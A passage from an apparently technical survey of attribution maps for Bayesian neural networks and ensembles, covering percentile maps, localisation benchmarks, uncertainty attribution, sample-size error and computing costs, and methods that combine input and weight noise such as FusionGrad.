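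Several posterior peaks can also produce one cluster. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so the gradient map stays the same. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) finds that most peaks are equivalent in this sense, though some real differences remain even in very simple networks. In the MultiSWAG experiments, samples from different peaks were easy to tell apart in narrow networks but overlapped in wide ones.

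### Finding digits on photographs

Bykov and colleagues also compared these summaries on the 10,000 test images in their experiment with digits pasted onto photographs. The results first appeared in the 2021 preprint. Each cell below gives the AUC, then the mass accuracy. A random map has an AUC of 0.50 and a mass accuracy of 0.25.

| Map | Ensemble | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | – | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.92 |
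| Mean | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| 5th percentile | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.99 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.94 |

(The ensemble has no point estimate because its networks were trained separately.)

The mean map did not beat the point-estimate map on AUC. Both were close to chance, even though most of their positive relevance fell on the digit. This is probably because AUC uses signed scores, while mass accuracy ignores negative ones. If the background scores are close to zero, and half of the digit's pixels have clearly positive scores and half clearly negative ones, the positive half ranks above the background and the negative half below it, which gives an AUC of 0.50.

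This also suggests why the 95th percentile did so well. If a pixel's scores are roughly Gaussian across samples, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, its 95th percentile is about $\mu_i + 1.64\,s_i$ and its 5th is about $\mu_i - 1.64\,s_i$. Where scores vary more on the digit than on the background, the digit's pixels rank above the background at the 95th percentile and below it at the 5th. The results fit this pattern closely. For the Laplace samples, the AUC was 0.86 at the 95th percentile and 0.15 at the 5th, nearly symmetric around 0.50.

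High percentiles mark more of the image, but that alone can't explain their higher AUC, because adding the same amount to every score would mark more pixels without changing their order, and AUC depends only on order. AUC improves because high percentiles mark more of the digit in particular. But mass accuracy fell for the ensemble, as the share of positive relevance outside the digit rose from 6% in the mean map to 23% in the 95th percentile map.

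Absolute scores from a single network might achieve much of the same gain, because they would also rank the digit's negative pixels above the background. The comparison doesn't include such a map. Even setting the negative scores in the mean map to zero could raise its AUC to as much as 0.75, close to the UAI+ results, in the half-positive, half-negative case.

The 5th percentile has the opposite strength. For the ensemble, practically all of the map's positive relevance was on the digit, though most of the digit was left unmarked. The map was less reliable for the Laplace samples, where mass accuracy averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average can hardly vary more, so nearly every image must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. In roughly a fifth of the images, the map had essentially no positive relevance on the digit.

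The comparison would be cleaner if every map marked the same area. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind on voltage recordings in which the location of each disturbance is known. If the disturbance covers $L$ time points, the $L$ highest-scoring points are marked, and the score is the number of points in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. On the seven disturbance types short enough for the test to be informative, the mean map of five networks scored 0.299 and a single network's map 0.257. Mass accuracy, however, fell from 0.173 for the single network to 0.147 for the mean. Averaging can therefore improve the choice of the top points while spreading relevance more widely. Applying the same measure to percentile maps of the digits would show how much of their lead remains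 when every map marks the same number of pixels.

### Finding cancer cells

Bykov and colleagues ran their second test on microscope images of lung tissue from 200 patients. They trained a VGG-16 network with dropout to tell cancerous from non-cancerous patches, and it reached 87% accuracy. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the images, and the researchers used these marks as the mask for the AUC.

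| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.653 |
| Mean | 0.664 |
| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| 50th percentile | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |

The AUC rises with every step up in percentile, but much less than on the digits. The gap of 0.011 between the mean and the point estimate may not mean much, because the standard deviation across images is about 0.17 and the paper reports no paired test. Even the 1st percentile is above chance. A larger spread of scores on the cancer cells therefore can't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would push the lowest percentile below 0.50, as it did on the digits.

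Bykov and colleagues suggest using high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumour is the main danger, and low percentiles to show a pathologist the most reliable evidence first. They did not test either use with pathologists.

Low percentiles look better when the test measures the network's output instead of using an outline. In the 2020 preprint, Bykov and colleagues replaced pixels with random values, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracked the score for the correct class. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the score fell faster with the 5th and 25th percentile maps than with ordinary LRP, especially over the first 12% of pixels. The 5th percentile also did better on 300 ImageNet photographs. This experiment shows that the test can be run on each percentile map separately, but the 2025 paper leaves out such tests on the grounds that they assume a single map per prediction.

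Removing pixels from the top of the ranking favors maps whose first few pixels are correct, while AUC favors maps that cover the whole object. A low percentile is better for a user who wants only the few pixels that matter most, and a high one is better for a user who wants to miss nothing.

### Spread over weights and spread over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad also produces one map for each noisy copy of the input, and one could compute the variance or percentiles of these maps in the same way. That spread would measure how much one network's map changes near the input, while the spread over posterior samples measures how much the maps from plausible networks differ for the same input.

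The spread of the maps under input noise can be zero while their spread across posterior samples is large, and vice versa. The linear network $2x_1$ has no spread under input noise, although each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. If the data determine the weights of the toy network $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ exactly, the posterior spread is zero. At (1, 1), however, half of the noisy copies have the map (3, −2) and half have (0, 1), so each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 under input noise.

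*Sampling Matters in Explanations* (2025) defines "explanation certainty" over altered copies of the input, and argues that added noise can lower this certainty by making the copies unlike natural images. High certainty in this sense doesn't imply that another plausible network would give a similar map.

The two sources of spread can also mix. Some attribution methods use random numbers themselves, as LIME does when it alters the input, so their maps vary even when the network stays the same. Chen and colleagues separate the contributions with the law of total variance. If $\xi$ stands for the method's own randomness, the variance of a pixel's score is

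$$\operatorname{Var}(R_i) = \operatorname{Var}_W\big(\mathbb E_\xi[R_i \mid W]\big) + \mathbb E_W\big[\operatorname{Var}_\xi(R_i \mid W)\big].$$

The first term is disagreement between networks and the second is variation within each network. Running LIME once per network, as Chen and colleagues did, gives only their sum. Separating them requires at least two runs on some of the networks.

Even when the spread in scores comes only from the weights, it depends on the sampler. Chen and colleagues note that if the samples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the next sample's score falls between the $k$th and $l$th of $M$ sorted scores with probability at least $(l - k)/(M + 1)$. For the pixel with split scores, an eleventh network would score between −0.10 and 0.90 with probability at least 9/11, or about 82%. This guarantee applies only to another network from the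 same sampler, and the sampler's distribution may be far from the exact posterior.

### Explaining the model's uncertainty

Other methods map which pixels make the model's prediction uncertain. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* presents these maps alongside ordinary heatmaps for Bayesian deepfake detectors.

For a classifier, the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy $H$ of the mean class probabilities, which splits into two parts:

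$$H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big] = \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{average doubt within each network}}.$$

If all the networks give two classes 50% each, the total entropy is 0.69 nats and none of it comes from disagreement. If half of the networks give one class 100% and the other half give the other class 100%, the total is the same, but all of it comes from disagreement. In the first case, the networks may have identical attribution maps even though the prediction is as uncertain as it can be.

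*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduces UA-Backprop, which divides this uncertainty among the pixels. The method first splits the uncertainty among the class probabilities, then among the class scores of each sampled network, and finally among the pixels. The last step uses a magnitude map for each class score, rescaled to add up to 1. Averaging over the networks gives a map whose values are never negative and add up to the total uncertainty. UA-Backprop therefore also averages over weight samples, but it weights each class's map by that class's share of the uncertainty.

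To test UA-Backprop, Wang and colleagues blurred the 2% or 5% of pixels that contributed most to the disagreement term and measured how far that term fell. Averaged over four image datasets, the maximum reduction was 61% for UA-Backprop, 54% for the plain gradient of the uncertainty and 56% for SmoothGrad applied to the uncertainty. But a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses blurred images did better than UA-Backprop on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers.

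For a numerical output, there is an exact link between the uncertainty of the prediction and the spread of the maps. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* starts from maps $R$ whose scores add up to the output of each network. The variance of the output across networks is then the sum of all the covariances between scores:

$$\operatorname{Var}_m(f_m) = \sum_{i,j} \operatorname{Cov}_m(R_i, R_j).$$

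A variance map shows the terms with $i = j$, which are the variances of the individual scores. The other terms are covariances and can cancel them. At the input (1, 1), the networks $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ have the gradient-times-input maps (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each score has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −1, so the sum is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. The networks attribute their predictions to different features, but both predict 2. At (3, 1), the maps are (6, 0) and (0, 2), the variances are 9 and 1, and the covariance is −3. The sum is $9 + 1 - 6 = 4$, which is the variance of the predictions 6 and 2.

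The covariances also distinguish the two cases that look the same in percentile maps. The covariance is negative for alternatives such as (2, 0) and (0, 2), and positive for (2, 2) and (0, 0).

In practice, the variances alone worked slightly better. The researchers trained ensembles of ten networks on each of seven tabular datasets, removed features in order of their contribution to the uncertainty, and measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. The variance of the LRP scores averaged 0.269, a version that added each feature's covariances averaged 0.284, and the gradient of the output variance averaged 0.482. But they tested only the 100 most uncertain predictions in each dataset. This leaves out inputs like (1, 1), where a variance map is most misleading because the maps differ while the predictions agree.

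The same paper shows how such maps can reveal gaps in the training data. Five networks learned to classify faces as male or female from a training set that left out every photograph of a person with eyeglasses. On faces with eyeglasses, the variance maps highlighted the glasses, and further training on the missing photographs greatly reduced the variance there. The test was favourable because it used the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen most after the extra training.

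## Number of samples and computing cost

The cost of an averaged map has three parts: obtaining a sampler, drawing each sample and computing one map per sample. For one image and $M$ samples, the total is

$$C_{\text{obtain}} + M\,(C_{\text{draw}} + C_{\text{map}}).$$

The first part arises only once, so it matters most to someone who wants a few maps, while the other two matter most to someone explaining millions of predictions. The table compares the samplers for a network with $P$ weights and an input with $d$ values.

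| Sampler | To obtain it | To store it | To draw one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | Nothing | $P$ numbers | $d$ random numbers |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Nothing, if the network trained with dropout | $P$ numbers | One random number per unit in the dropout layers |
| NoiseGrad | Accuracy checks at a few noise levels | $P$ numbers | $P$ random numbers |
| Diagonal Laplace | Curvature estimates from the training data | $2P$ numbers | $P$ random numbers |
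| KFAC Laplace | Curvature estimates from the training data | $P$ numbers and two matrices per layer | $P$ random numbers and two matrix products per layer |
| Mean-field variational | Training with a different objective | $2P$ numbers | $P$ random numbers |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ training runs | $MP$ numbers | Nothing |
| HMC and similar methods | Training, then a long sampling run | $MP$ numbers | Nothing |

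### The error of an average

Suppose that a feature's score has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across samples. If the samples are independent, their variances add, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A_m\Big) = \frac{1}{M^2}\,M s^2 = \frac{s^2}{M}.$$

The standard error of the average is the square root, $s/\sqrt M$. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

The number of weights doesn't appear in this derivation because each sampled network contributes one score per feature, whatever its size. A larger network needs more samples only if these scores vary more between samples, which means a larger $s$. By contrast, computing the average on a grid with just two values per weight would take $2^P$ networks for a network with $P$ weights.

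If the standard deviation of a feature's attribution is twice its mean, averaging 100 samples leaves a standard error of $2/\sqrt{100}$, or 20% of the mean. Reducing the error to 5% takes 1,600 samples. Ranking features correctly can take even more. If two features have mean attributions of 1 and 0.8, and their attributions vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, averages over 100 samples put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

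The number of networks needed depends strongly on the base method. For plain gradients on Imagenette, Woerl and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 across training runs, so an average over 100 networks would still be off by about 17% of the length of the mean map. Reducing the error to 10% would take 287 networks. For Grad-CAM at the top layer, the ratio was 2.36, so 18 networks would be enough to reach the same 10% error.

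Averages of gradient magnitudes, like BayesGrad's, need fewer samples to reach a given relative error than averages of signed gradients. If a gradient is Gaussian with mean zero, the standard deviation of its absolute value is 0.76 times the mean absolute value, so averaging 100 samples leaves a standard error of about 8% of the mean.

### Percentiles need more samples

A percentile far from the median depends on the few samples in the tail, where neighbouring scores lie far apart. For large $M$, the standard error of the percentile at level $\alpha$ is approximately

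$$\frac{1}{p(q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{M}},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the true percentile and $p(q_\alpha)$ is the probability density of the scores there. The density shrinks towards the tails faster than the square root does, so the error grows. For Gaussian scores, the formula gives these values:

| Summary | Standard error | Samples needed to match a mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1.00\,s/\sqrt M$ | 100 |
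| Median | $1.25\,s/\sqrt M$ | 157 |
| 25th or 75th percentile | $1.36\,s/\sqrt M$ | 186 |
| 5th or 95th percentile | $2.11\,s/\sqrt M$ | 447 |
| 1st or 99th percentile | $3.73\,s/\sqrt M$ | 1,394 |

With 100 samples, only five scores lie above the 95th percentile, and the 1st percentile is the lowest score. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) similarly argue in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that, for predictions, estimating a mean takes fewer samples, and possibly different ones, than accurately estimating a tail probability.

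Percentiles also take more memory. A mean needs only a running total, and a variance needs two, but an exact percentile requires storing every map. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 100 maps contain 15 million scores, or 60 megabytes at four bytes each. Sorting the scores across maps takes time proportional to $d\,M\log M$, which is usually small compared with the time needed to compute the maps.

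### Sample sizes in published work

| Work | Samples | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues, *SmoothGrad* | 50 | Visual judgement: little apparent change beyond 50 |
| Bykov and colleagues, *NoiseGrad* | 25 to 50 | Visual judgement: maps of two photographs stopped changing at 25 |
| Akita and colleagues, *BayesGrad* | 100 | No comparison of sample sizes |
| Bykov and colleagues, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* | 100 | Described as sufficient, without a convergence test |

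The two recommendations based on visual judgement are weak evidence that the averages have converged. Averaging 50 samples cuts the error from $s$ to $0.14s$, and averaging 100 cuts it only to $0.10s$. A viewer would therefore see little change after 50 samples even if the remaining error were larger than the scores of the fainter features.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* claims that 100 samples give a stable estimate of a map's uncertainty, which takes more samples than a stable estimate of its mean. With 100 samples, the 5th and 95th percentiles of a pixel with Gaussian scores have a standard error of about $0.21s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. This error matters more when a pathologist reads a single map than when a localisation score is averaged over thousands of images.

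A simple check that needs no extra maps is to average the maps from each half of the samples separately and compare the two averages. If the samples are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of $2s/\sqrt M$, twice the standard error of the full average.

### Running times

If a map costs $E$ and a random number costs $F$, including the work of applying it, the costs per sample for SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad are

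$$E + dF \quad\text{and}\quad E + PF.$$

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so NoiseGrad can take at most about 74 times as long as SmoothGrad. It comes close to that limit only if computing the map costs almost nothing. For a slow attribution method, $E$ dominates both sums and the times are nearly equal. (The *NoiseGrad* paper appears to print its inequalities the wrong way round, giving $E > PF$ for fast methods and $E < PF$ for slow ones.)

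Bykov and colleagues timed both methods on a ResNet-18 with 100 samples each. On a GPU, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad with plain gradients and about twice as long with Integrated Gradients. If the images had the usual size, these ratios imply that drawing and applying the weight noise took about seven times as long as computing a gradient map, and that Integrated Gradients took about as long as seven gradient maps. That is fast for a method that often uses dozens of steps, but a GPU can process many steps at once. On a CPU, the two methods took about the same time because computing the maps took most of it.

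The gap on the graphics card shrinks if each weight sample is used for a batch of $B$ images, since the computation per image falls to $E + PF/B$. With 100 images, the noise would add about 7% to the time for a gradient map instead of 700%. But all the images then share the same sampling errors, so averaging a benchmark score over many images no longer removes those errors.

Input noise has another advantage for a single image, because all the noisy copies can pass through the same network in one batch. Dropout shares this advantage because each copy in the batch can have its own mask. It also needs few random numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but dropout on its inputs takes only 4,096 random choices. Bykov and colleagues accordingly say that a dropout sample takes about as much computation as an ordinary map.

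A stored ensemble doesn't require sampling any weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) gives timings for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The forces are the negative gradient of the energy with respect to the atoms' positions, so they take the same kind of computation as a gradient map. An ensemble of five networks took 0.03 seconds on the test set, while two variational networks with 20 weight samples each took 0.64 and 0.71 seconds. The variational networks therefore took five to six times as long per sample. However, if the standard deviation across samples is $s$ in both cases, an average over five networks has a standard error of $0.45s$, compared with $0.22s$ for 20 samples.

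### When only the last layers vary

If the early layers are the same in every sample, most of the work for a signed average needs doing only once. Let $h(x)$ be the output of the fixed layers, $J$ its matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, and $g_W$ the rest of the network. By the chain rule,

$$\mathbb E_W\big[\nabla_x\, g_W(h(x))\big] = J^\top\,\mathbb E_W\big[\nabla_h\, g_W(h)\big].$$

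One can average the gradients where the fixed layers end, then backpropagate the average through those layers once. For a VGG-16 with dropout only near the output, using 100 samples this way takes much less computation than producing 100 full maps. The shortcut doesn't work for percentiles or magnitude averages, which require each sample's complete map.

*σTransfer* (2026) describes a last-layer version of the Laplace approximation that freezes all earlier layers at their trained values. The class scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so the signed average of their gradients is exactly the map for the mean weights. Sampling is therefore useful only for other summaries, such as percentiles or the gradients of averaged probabilities.

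### Training and storage

Bykov and colleagues chose multiplicative noise for NoiseGrad because most approximate posteriors require either full retraining or second derivatives, and they considered both computationally demanding. The amount of computation needed for second derivatives depends heavily on the approximation. *σTransfer* explains that the full Laplace approximation needs a matrix inversion, which takes on the order of $P^3$ operations for $P$ weights, or about $10^{21}$ for ten million weights.

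The Kronecker-factored version, by contrast, is practical. *Position: Curvature Matrices Should Be Democratized via Linear Operators* (2025) reports measurements on an image classifier with 26 million weights and a language model with 124 million. Storing the factors raised memory use by at most 10 to 20% compared with computing a gradient. Applying the finished approximation to a vector took 0.1 to 0.2 times as long as computing a gradient. Drawing a sample is a similar operation, so it should add little to the computation needed for a map.

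Variational training no longer has to cost much more than ordinary training. IVON, an optimiser from 2024, learns a mean and a variance for every weight. At each step it draws weights $W$ from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient $g$ of the loss there, and estimates each weight's curvature as

$$\hat h_i = g_i\,\frac{W_i - \mu_i}{s_i^2}.$$

This is the same identity that gives a SmoothGrad map from function values, applied to the weights and one derivative higher. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) notes that it adds only one vector multiplication, so it takes as much computation as Adam, a standard optimiser. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) also reports that training takes nearly the same amount of computation. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025),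 switching optimisers meant changing a few lines of code for language models in which only small added matrices are trained.

A sampler that needs little compute can still be a poor one. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, used IVON's default settings on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 85.4% for an ordinary network to 87.4%, but the predicted probabilities were much worse, with the average log-probability of the correct class falling from −0.44 to −1.62.

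Deep ensembles take a lot of computation to train at the sample sizes that averaging needs. Bykov and colleagues trained 100 networks for 20 passes through the data each in their digit experiment, or 2,000 passes in total. The dropout and Laplace versions took 100 passes each. Small ensembles can train in about the same time as variational networks. In the experiments on atomic forces with the larger dataset, five networks took 1.3 hours to train, compared with 1.2 and 0.9 hours for the two variational networks.

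An ensemble also requires storing $M$ complete sets of weights, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes. For a ResNet-18 at four bytes per weight, that is 45 megabytes per network and 4.5 gigabytes for 100. The weights can stay on disk, because the exchange rule lets one process the networks one at a time, each on a whole batch of images. This also works for the log of the mean probability, with one running total for the probabilities and another for their gradients.

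### Posterior sampling in large networks

Recent samplers need far less computation than the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues because they start from trained networks and use a small batch of the data at each step. Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate these methods and helped develop some of them, report that sampling now takes roughly as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long.

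For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, Sommer and colleagues ran eight chains, each starting from a different trained network. Each chain took 5,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps with batches of 512 images, which is about 150 passes through CIFAR-10. The eight chains made about 1,200 passes in total, in addition to the initial training. Keeping every 100th sampling step gave 800 samples. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a sampling budget of about half the original training budget. These samplers need less computation than HMC, but they omit its exact accept-or-reject step and so retain some bias.

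Other measurements are less favourable. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), ensembles with posterior sampling took 12 and 8 times as long per member as ordinary ensembles on two small datasets, but they also predicted better. On one dataset, a single member with its posterior samples assigned higher probability to the correct answers than an ordinary ensemble of 8,000 networks. The choice of sampler may partly explain why measurements of computing time disagree. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) introduces a sampler that is 7 to 9 times faster than an earlier one for such ensembles. If the less favourable measurements used the earlier sampler, the faster one would bring the computing time close to that of ordinary training.

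Using the samples can now take more computation than producing them. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from recent Bayesian networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from a single network, even with the work spread over several processors. Averaging over all 800 ResNet-18 samples would likewise require computing 800 gradient maps per image.

A mean map probably doesn't need them all, because samples from the same chain tend to stay in one region of the posterior. Suppose that a score has variance $b^2$ between chains and $w^2$ within each chain. With $K$ chains and $S$ independent samples from each, the variance of the average is

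$$\frac{b^2}{K} + \frac{w^2}{KS}.$$

More samples per chain reduce only the second term. If the two variances are equal, averaging 800 samples from eight chains is about as precise as averaging 16 independent samples. Using ten samples per chain instead of 100 then raises the standard error by only 4% and cuts the number of maps to 80. The split between the two variances is unknown for attribution maps, but it can be estimated by comparing the chains' separate averages. Sommer and Rügamer still recommend storing all the samples, since disk space is cheap and they may be needed for other summaries. The 800 networks would take 36 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

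The largest examples they list are an image classifier with 73 million weights and a Llama 3 language model in which the sampler varied 218 million of the 8 billion weights. They consider sampling billions of weights infeasible for most practitioners and suggest sampling a subset while keeping the rest fixed. At two bytes per weight, 100 samples of the Llama subset would take 44 gigabytes, compared with 1.6 terabytes for 100 complete models. Sampling a subset reduces computation less than storage, because each sample's map still requires a pass through the fixed weights. The exception is when all the fixed weights come before the sampled ones and only a signed average is needed.

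## Combining input noise with weight samples

A map can average over weight samples and noisy inputs at the same time. The combined map is

$$\bar A_{\text{both}}(x) = \mathbb E_{W}\,\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\big[A(x+\varepsilon,\, W)\big],$$

where $W$ comes from the posterior or a substitute for it, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise that is independent of $W$. Setting the input noise to zero leaves weight-space averaging, and fixing the weights at $\hat W$ leaves input-space averaging.

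### The gradient of the blurred mean function

Blurring every sampled network and then averaging them gives the same function as averaging the networks and then blurring the result:

$$\bar f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E_W\big[\mathbb E_\varepsilon[f_W(x+\varepsilon)]\big] = \mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\bar f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The SmoothGrad identity moves the derivative inside the average over noise, and the exchange rule moves it inside the average over weights. For signed gradients, therefore,

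$$\nabla \bar f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E_W\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f_W(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb E_\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_W\big[\nabla f_W(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

We can average over weight samples and input noise in either order, as long as the gradients have a finite average length. The resulting map describes a system that averages its outputs over both the weight samples and the noisy copies of the input.

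For example, adding a small ripple to the model with two equal features gives $f_W(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + 0.1\sin(50x_1)$. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.1, but it adds 5 to the first feature's gradient at (0, 0). Suppose there are two weight samples, (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the input noise has $\sigma = 0.1$.

| Map at (0, 0) | Network with weights (2, 0) | Average over both networks |
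|---|---|---|
| No input noise | (7, 0) | (6, 1) |
| Averaged over input noise | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

Averaging over input noise removes the ripple that both networks share, but no amount of noise removes the effect of the difference between their weights. Averaging over the networks removes that effect. Only the map that combines both averages shows that the two features are equally informative.

Magnitudes break the link to a function. Let $g = \nabla f_W(x+\varepsilon)$ be the gradient for one weight sample and one noisy copy. Splitting the variance of $g$ by its source gives

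$$\mathbb E\|g\|^2 = \|\nabla \bar f_\sigma(x)\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}_W\big(\mathbb E_\varepsilon[g]\big) + \mathbb E_W\big[\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}_\varepsilon(g)\big].$$

An average of squared lengths therefore adds disagreement between the networks, and variation within each network, to the slope of the blurred mean function.

The order of averaging matters if one takes magnitudes between the two averages. The table shows this for a single feature at $x = 0$, with two pairs of networks.

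| Procedure | Both networks compute $\lvert x\rvert$ | Networks compute $3x$ and $-3x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed gradients throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Average magnitudes throughout | 1 | 3 |
| Average over noise, take magnitudes, average over networks | 0 | 3 |
| Average over networks, take magnitudes, average over noise | 1 | 0 |

### BayesSmoothGrad and FusionGrad

Akita and colleagues combined input noise with weight samples in 2018, in a method called BayesSmoothGrad. The method draws weights with Monte Carlo dropout, adds Gaussian noise to the atom vectors and averages the lengths of the gradients, so its scores are not the gradient of an averaged function.

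FusionGrad, which Bykov and colleagues introduced in *NoiseGrad*, multiplies the trained weights by random factors and adds Gaussian noise to the input. It can use any base method. The recommended settings are half of SmoothGrad's input noise, half of NoiseGrad's weight noise, and 10 samples of each, which makes 100 maps:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} A(x+\varepsilon_j,\, W_i).$$

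As written, this formula uses the same ten noisy inputs for all ten weight samples. The FusionGrad implementation in a tutorial for Quantus, the same laboratory's toolkit for testing explanations, instead draws new input noise for every map. By default, this implementation averages signed gradients.

### Inputs that noise makes meaningless

The blurred mean function is only worth explaining if a noisy input is still meaningful. This is true of photographs and measurements such as temperatures, but not of atom vectors. Akita and colleagues raise the same objection for word embeddings, the learned vectors that represent words.

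A rough calculation shows that such noise practically never moves a word vector to another word. Suppose that word vectors have 300 independent components with standard deviation 1, so that two unrelated words lie about 24.5 apart. Noise with $\sigma = 0.6$, about 10% of the range of the components, moves a vector by about 10.4. To end up nearer to some other given word, the vector would have to move 12.2 in that word's direction, which is 20 standard deviations of the noise. The noisy copies therefore spread over a region that contains no words. Real embeddings are less regular, and related words lie closer together, but noise can still move a vector in hundreds of directions, few of which lead to a word.

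The averaged map may still be good, since a network may behave sensibly between its word vectors, but the network wasn't trained on those points. For any type of input, its accuracy can be measured on noisy copies. If accuracy falls sharply at a noise level too low to smooth the map, averaging over weights alone is the better choice.

### Setting the two noise levels together

Two noise levels that are tolerable alone may ruin the predictions when combined, so FusionGrad halves both. Suppose that each source at its full level reduces the network's margin over chance by 5%. If the loss grows in proportion to the noise, two half-strength sources together also reduce the margin by 5%. If it grows with the square of the noise, as is common for small errors that average to zero, they reduce it by only 2.5%, and each level could be divided by 1.4 instead of 2 before the total loss reached 5%.

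In the appendix to *NoiseGrad*, Bykov and colleagues instead fix the input noise at 10% and raise the weight noise until the two together lower accuracy by about 5%. This is safer than the halving rule because it measures the joint effect instead of guessing it, but it can select a different level of weight noise.

Neither rule suits genuine posterior samples. Halving the spread of the posterior would change the Bayesian classifier being explained, so only the input noise can be adjusted.

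Bykov and colleagues also tried a grid of noise levels on the digits pasted onto photographs. With the best setting for each method, input noise (SmoothGrad) and weight noise (NoiseGrad) reached about the same AUC, and the combination (FusionGrad) reached a higher one. Part of that advantage may be automatic, because the grid for FusionGrad includes settings where one noise level is zero, so its best setting can't be worse than the best setting of SmoothGrad or NoiseGrad. If the noise levels were chosen and tested on the same 200 images, some improvement would also appear by chance.

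The Quantus tutorial illustrates the risk of skipping this step. It sets the weight noise to 0.5, above the range of 0.2 to 0.4 that worked on the digits, and FusionGrad ranks last of four methods on stability, localisation and sparseness. However, the tutorial uses only 17 images, and its stored scores are labelled "dummy".

### Variation that the other source leaves

Averaging over both input noise and weight samples helps only if each average removes variation that the other leaves. This is likely when the weight samples come from separately trained networks, because Woerl and colleagues found that attribution maps differ greatly between training runs and that adding input noise to Integrated Gradients hardly reduced the difference.

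The case for FusionGrad is weaker because its weight samples all surround one trained network. If training in the two-feature example ends at the weights (2, 0), neither kind of noise changes the average map, so FusionGrad also returns (2, 0). An ensemble with input noise would return something close to (1, 1). Mehrpanah and colleagues treat input noise and parameter noise as two ways of building a smooth stand-in for the network. That description fits FusionGrad well, so its two kinds of noise may largely duplicate each other's effect.

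### Dividing the samples

The number of maps says little about the precision of a combined average, because the maps may share weights or input noise. To see how much this matters, split the score of one feature into

$$A(x+\varepsilon, W) = \mu + a(W) + b(\varepsilon) + c(W, \varepsilon).$$

Here $\mu$ is the combined average, $a$ is the part that depends only on the weights, $b$ is the part that depends only on the input noise, and $c$ is the interaction, which depends on the particular pairing of weights and noise. $a$, $b$ and $c$ have mean zero and are uncorrelated, with variances $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_c$.

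Take $M$ weight samples with $K$ noisy inputs each. Every weight sample contributes one value of $a$, so averaging leaves $v_a/M$ of its variance, however many inputs there are. If all the weight samples share the same $K$ inputs, there are only $K$ different values of $b$. With fresh noise there are $MK$. The three possible schemes have these variances:

| Scheme | Variance of the average | With 100 maps, $v_a = v_b = 1$, $v_c = 0$ |
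|---|---|---|
| Same inputs for every weight sample | $\dfrac{v_a}{M} + \dfrac{v_b}{K} + \dfrac{v_c}{MK}$ | 0.20 |
| Fresh inputs for every weight sample | $\dfrac{v_a}{M} + \dfrac{v_b + v_c}{MK}$ | 0.11 |
| Independent pairs, $n$ in total | $\dfrac{v_a + v_b + v_c}{n}$ | 0.02 |

The last column uses $M = K = 10$ and $n = 100$. FusionGrad's printed formula has a variance of 0.20. Ten independent pairs would have the same variance with a tenth as many maps. The Quantus code has a variance of 0.11. If all the variation were interaction, the three schemes would have the same variance.

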